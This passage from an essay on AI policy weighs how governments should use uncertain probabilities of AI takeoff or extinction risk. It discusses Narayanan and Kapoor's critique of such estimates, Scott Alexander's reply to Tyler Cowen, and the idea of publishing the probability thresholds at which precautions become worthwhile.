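Even if a takeoff and a plateau are equally likely, there is a reason to prepare earlier for a takeoff. It would leave only months to respond, so any preparation that takes years would have to start beforehand. A plateau lasts a long time by definition, so people could do much of the adjustment after it had begun. However, some losses from a plateau, such as those on data centres already under construction, would also be hard to reverse.

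The probabilities still matter, even though these examples consider only preparation. If the credence in takeoff were 5%, the expected benefit of preparing for it would be only 0.5, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking.

### Should policymakers use such probabilities at all?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and think all of them fail:

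- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no close precedent.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects the size of an impact with its frequency and effects. No comparable theory covers technology and government.
- **The forecaster's record.** Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different, and ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate very small risks.

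They support the last point with a calculation that compares two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other is equally well informed but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which is better with a common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

Estimates also differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it to the people harmed, such as users of openly released AI models, and that an estimate based on intuition isn't enough. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates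 and help even if the risk is negligible.

Only part of this argument applies to acceleration. An event with a probability between 33% and 81% isn't rare, so the problem of detecting exaggerated estimates of small risks doesn't arise. The lack of close precedents is still a problem, as the gap between the returns to research on chips and in the whole economy shows. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is clearly defined. "Three years of progress on a named index within one year" could meet that condition, although a plateau would take much longer to confirm.

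In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander criticises the opposite use of uncertainty. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the results of radical technological change, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is only one distant possibility among many. Cowen concluded that we should "take the plunge". Alexander objects that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". He argues that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and that would be a reason to worry.

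Alexander also explains why listing many harmless possibilities doesn't make a harmful one unlikely. Thinking of a hundred stories in which the aliens are scientists, missionaries or traders wouldn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%. Precedents don't settle the matter either. None of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but Alexander can reply that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.

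The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but Alexander then adds that a statement about which we are totally uncertain should get a probability of 50%. This has the same flaw as counting stories about aliens, because "the ship is hostile", "the ship is empty" and "the ship wants to trade" can't all have a probability of 50%. Uncertainty doesn't support 50% any more than it supports safety. In the later essay on probabilities, Alexander says people who object to 50% for an AI catastrophe do so because they know quite a lot, for instance that most technologies don't destroy the world. Starting from such knowledge is better, and it makes the 50% rule irrelevant to most real questions.

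Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that assigning probabilities to unique events is acceptable in principle, but they think existing estimates about AI are too poorly supported to justify costly policies. Alexander himself describes probabilities about AI as more "lightly held" than those about Mars landings or a president's impeachment.

People still disagree about what to do when the estimates are poor. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why, under uncertainty, a good policy should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if the risk is high, and how they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk. The payoff table supports the first objection. A precaution that costs 1 and has no other benefit fails the "helpful even if the risk is negligible" test, even when the possible loss is 4 and taking the precaution is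 the better choice across the whole range of probabilities. If the possible loss were 100, refusing the precaution would make sense only for someone whose probability of acceleration was below 1%. A government that declines to give a number still acts as if the probability were above or below the threshold.

A government can decide on many policies without settling the dispute. Better security at AI companies protects against ordinary theft as well as against the misuse of very powerful systems. If the protection against ordinary theft justifies the cost, officials don't need to estimate the chance of acceleration. If it doesn't, they could publish the probability above which the policy is worthwhile, along with their range of estimates and the reasons for it. "This measure is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above one in four" is easier to explain and to challenge than a claim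 that the chance is 57%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is strongest when a measure restricts people's freedom and its threshold lies inside the range. A ban on releasing certain AI models openly, for instance, would immediately burden the people who use them, and reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree about whether it was worthwhile. A fifty-fifty prior would seem to settle such a case unless the threshold was exactly 50%, but the people burdened by the ban could fairly ask where the 50% came from.
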